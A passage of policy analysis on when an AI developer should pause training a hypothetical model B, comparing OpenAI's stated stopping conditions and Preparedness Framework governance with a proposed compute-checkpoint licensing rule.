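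In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it would respond, including by slowing or stopping, "whenever we find that proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk". This wording requires evidence of danger before the company stops. B's board has found only that nobody has shown B to be safe, so training could continue under such a rule. In the same statement, OpenAI also mentions stopping work on systems that it is "unable to sufficiently safeguard", which is closer to a safety case's presumption that a system is unsafe until shown otherwise. OpenAI itself decides whether either condition is met. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, its leaders can approve or reject their safety advisers' recommendations, with oversight from a board committee.

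A law that applied to every developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) commits OpenAI to pushing for mandatory national safety rules based on capability. Such rules would work well for finished models, which regulators can have tested. Before training, a regulator would know B's capabilities only from the developer's forecast, so the rule would depend on the same unsupported curve as the safety case. The regulator could avoid this by setting the checkpoints at specific amounts of compute, which the developer knows in advance, and testing capability at each one. B's developer might then be allowed to train only up to five times A's compute, and would need new permission, based on the test scores at that point, to go further.
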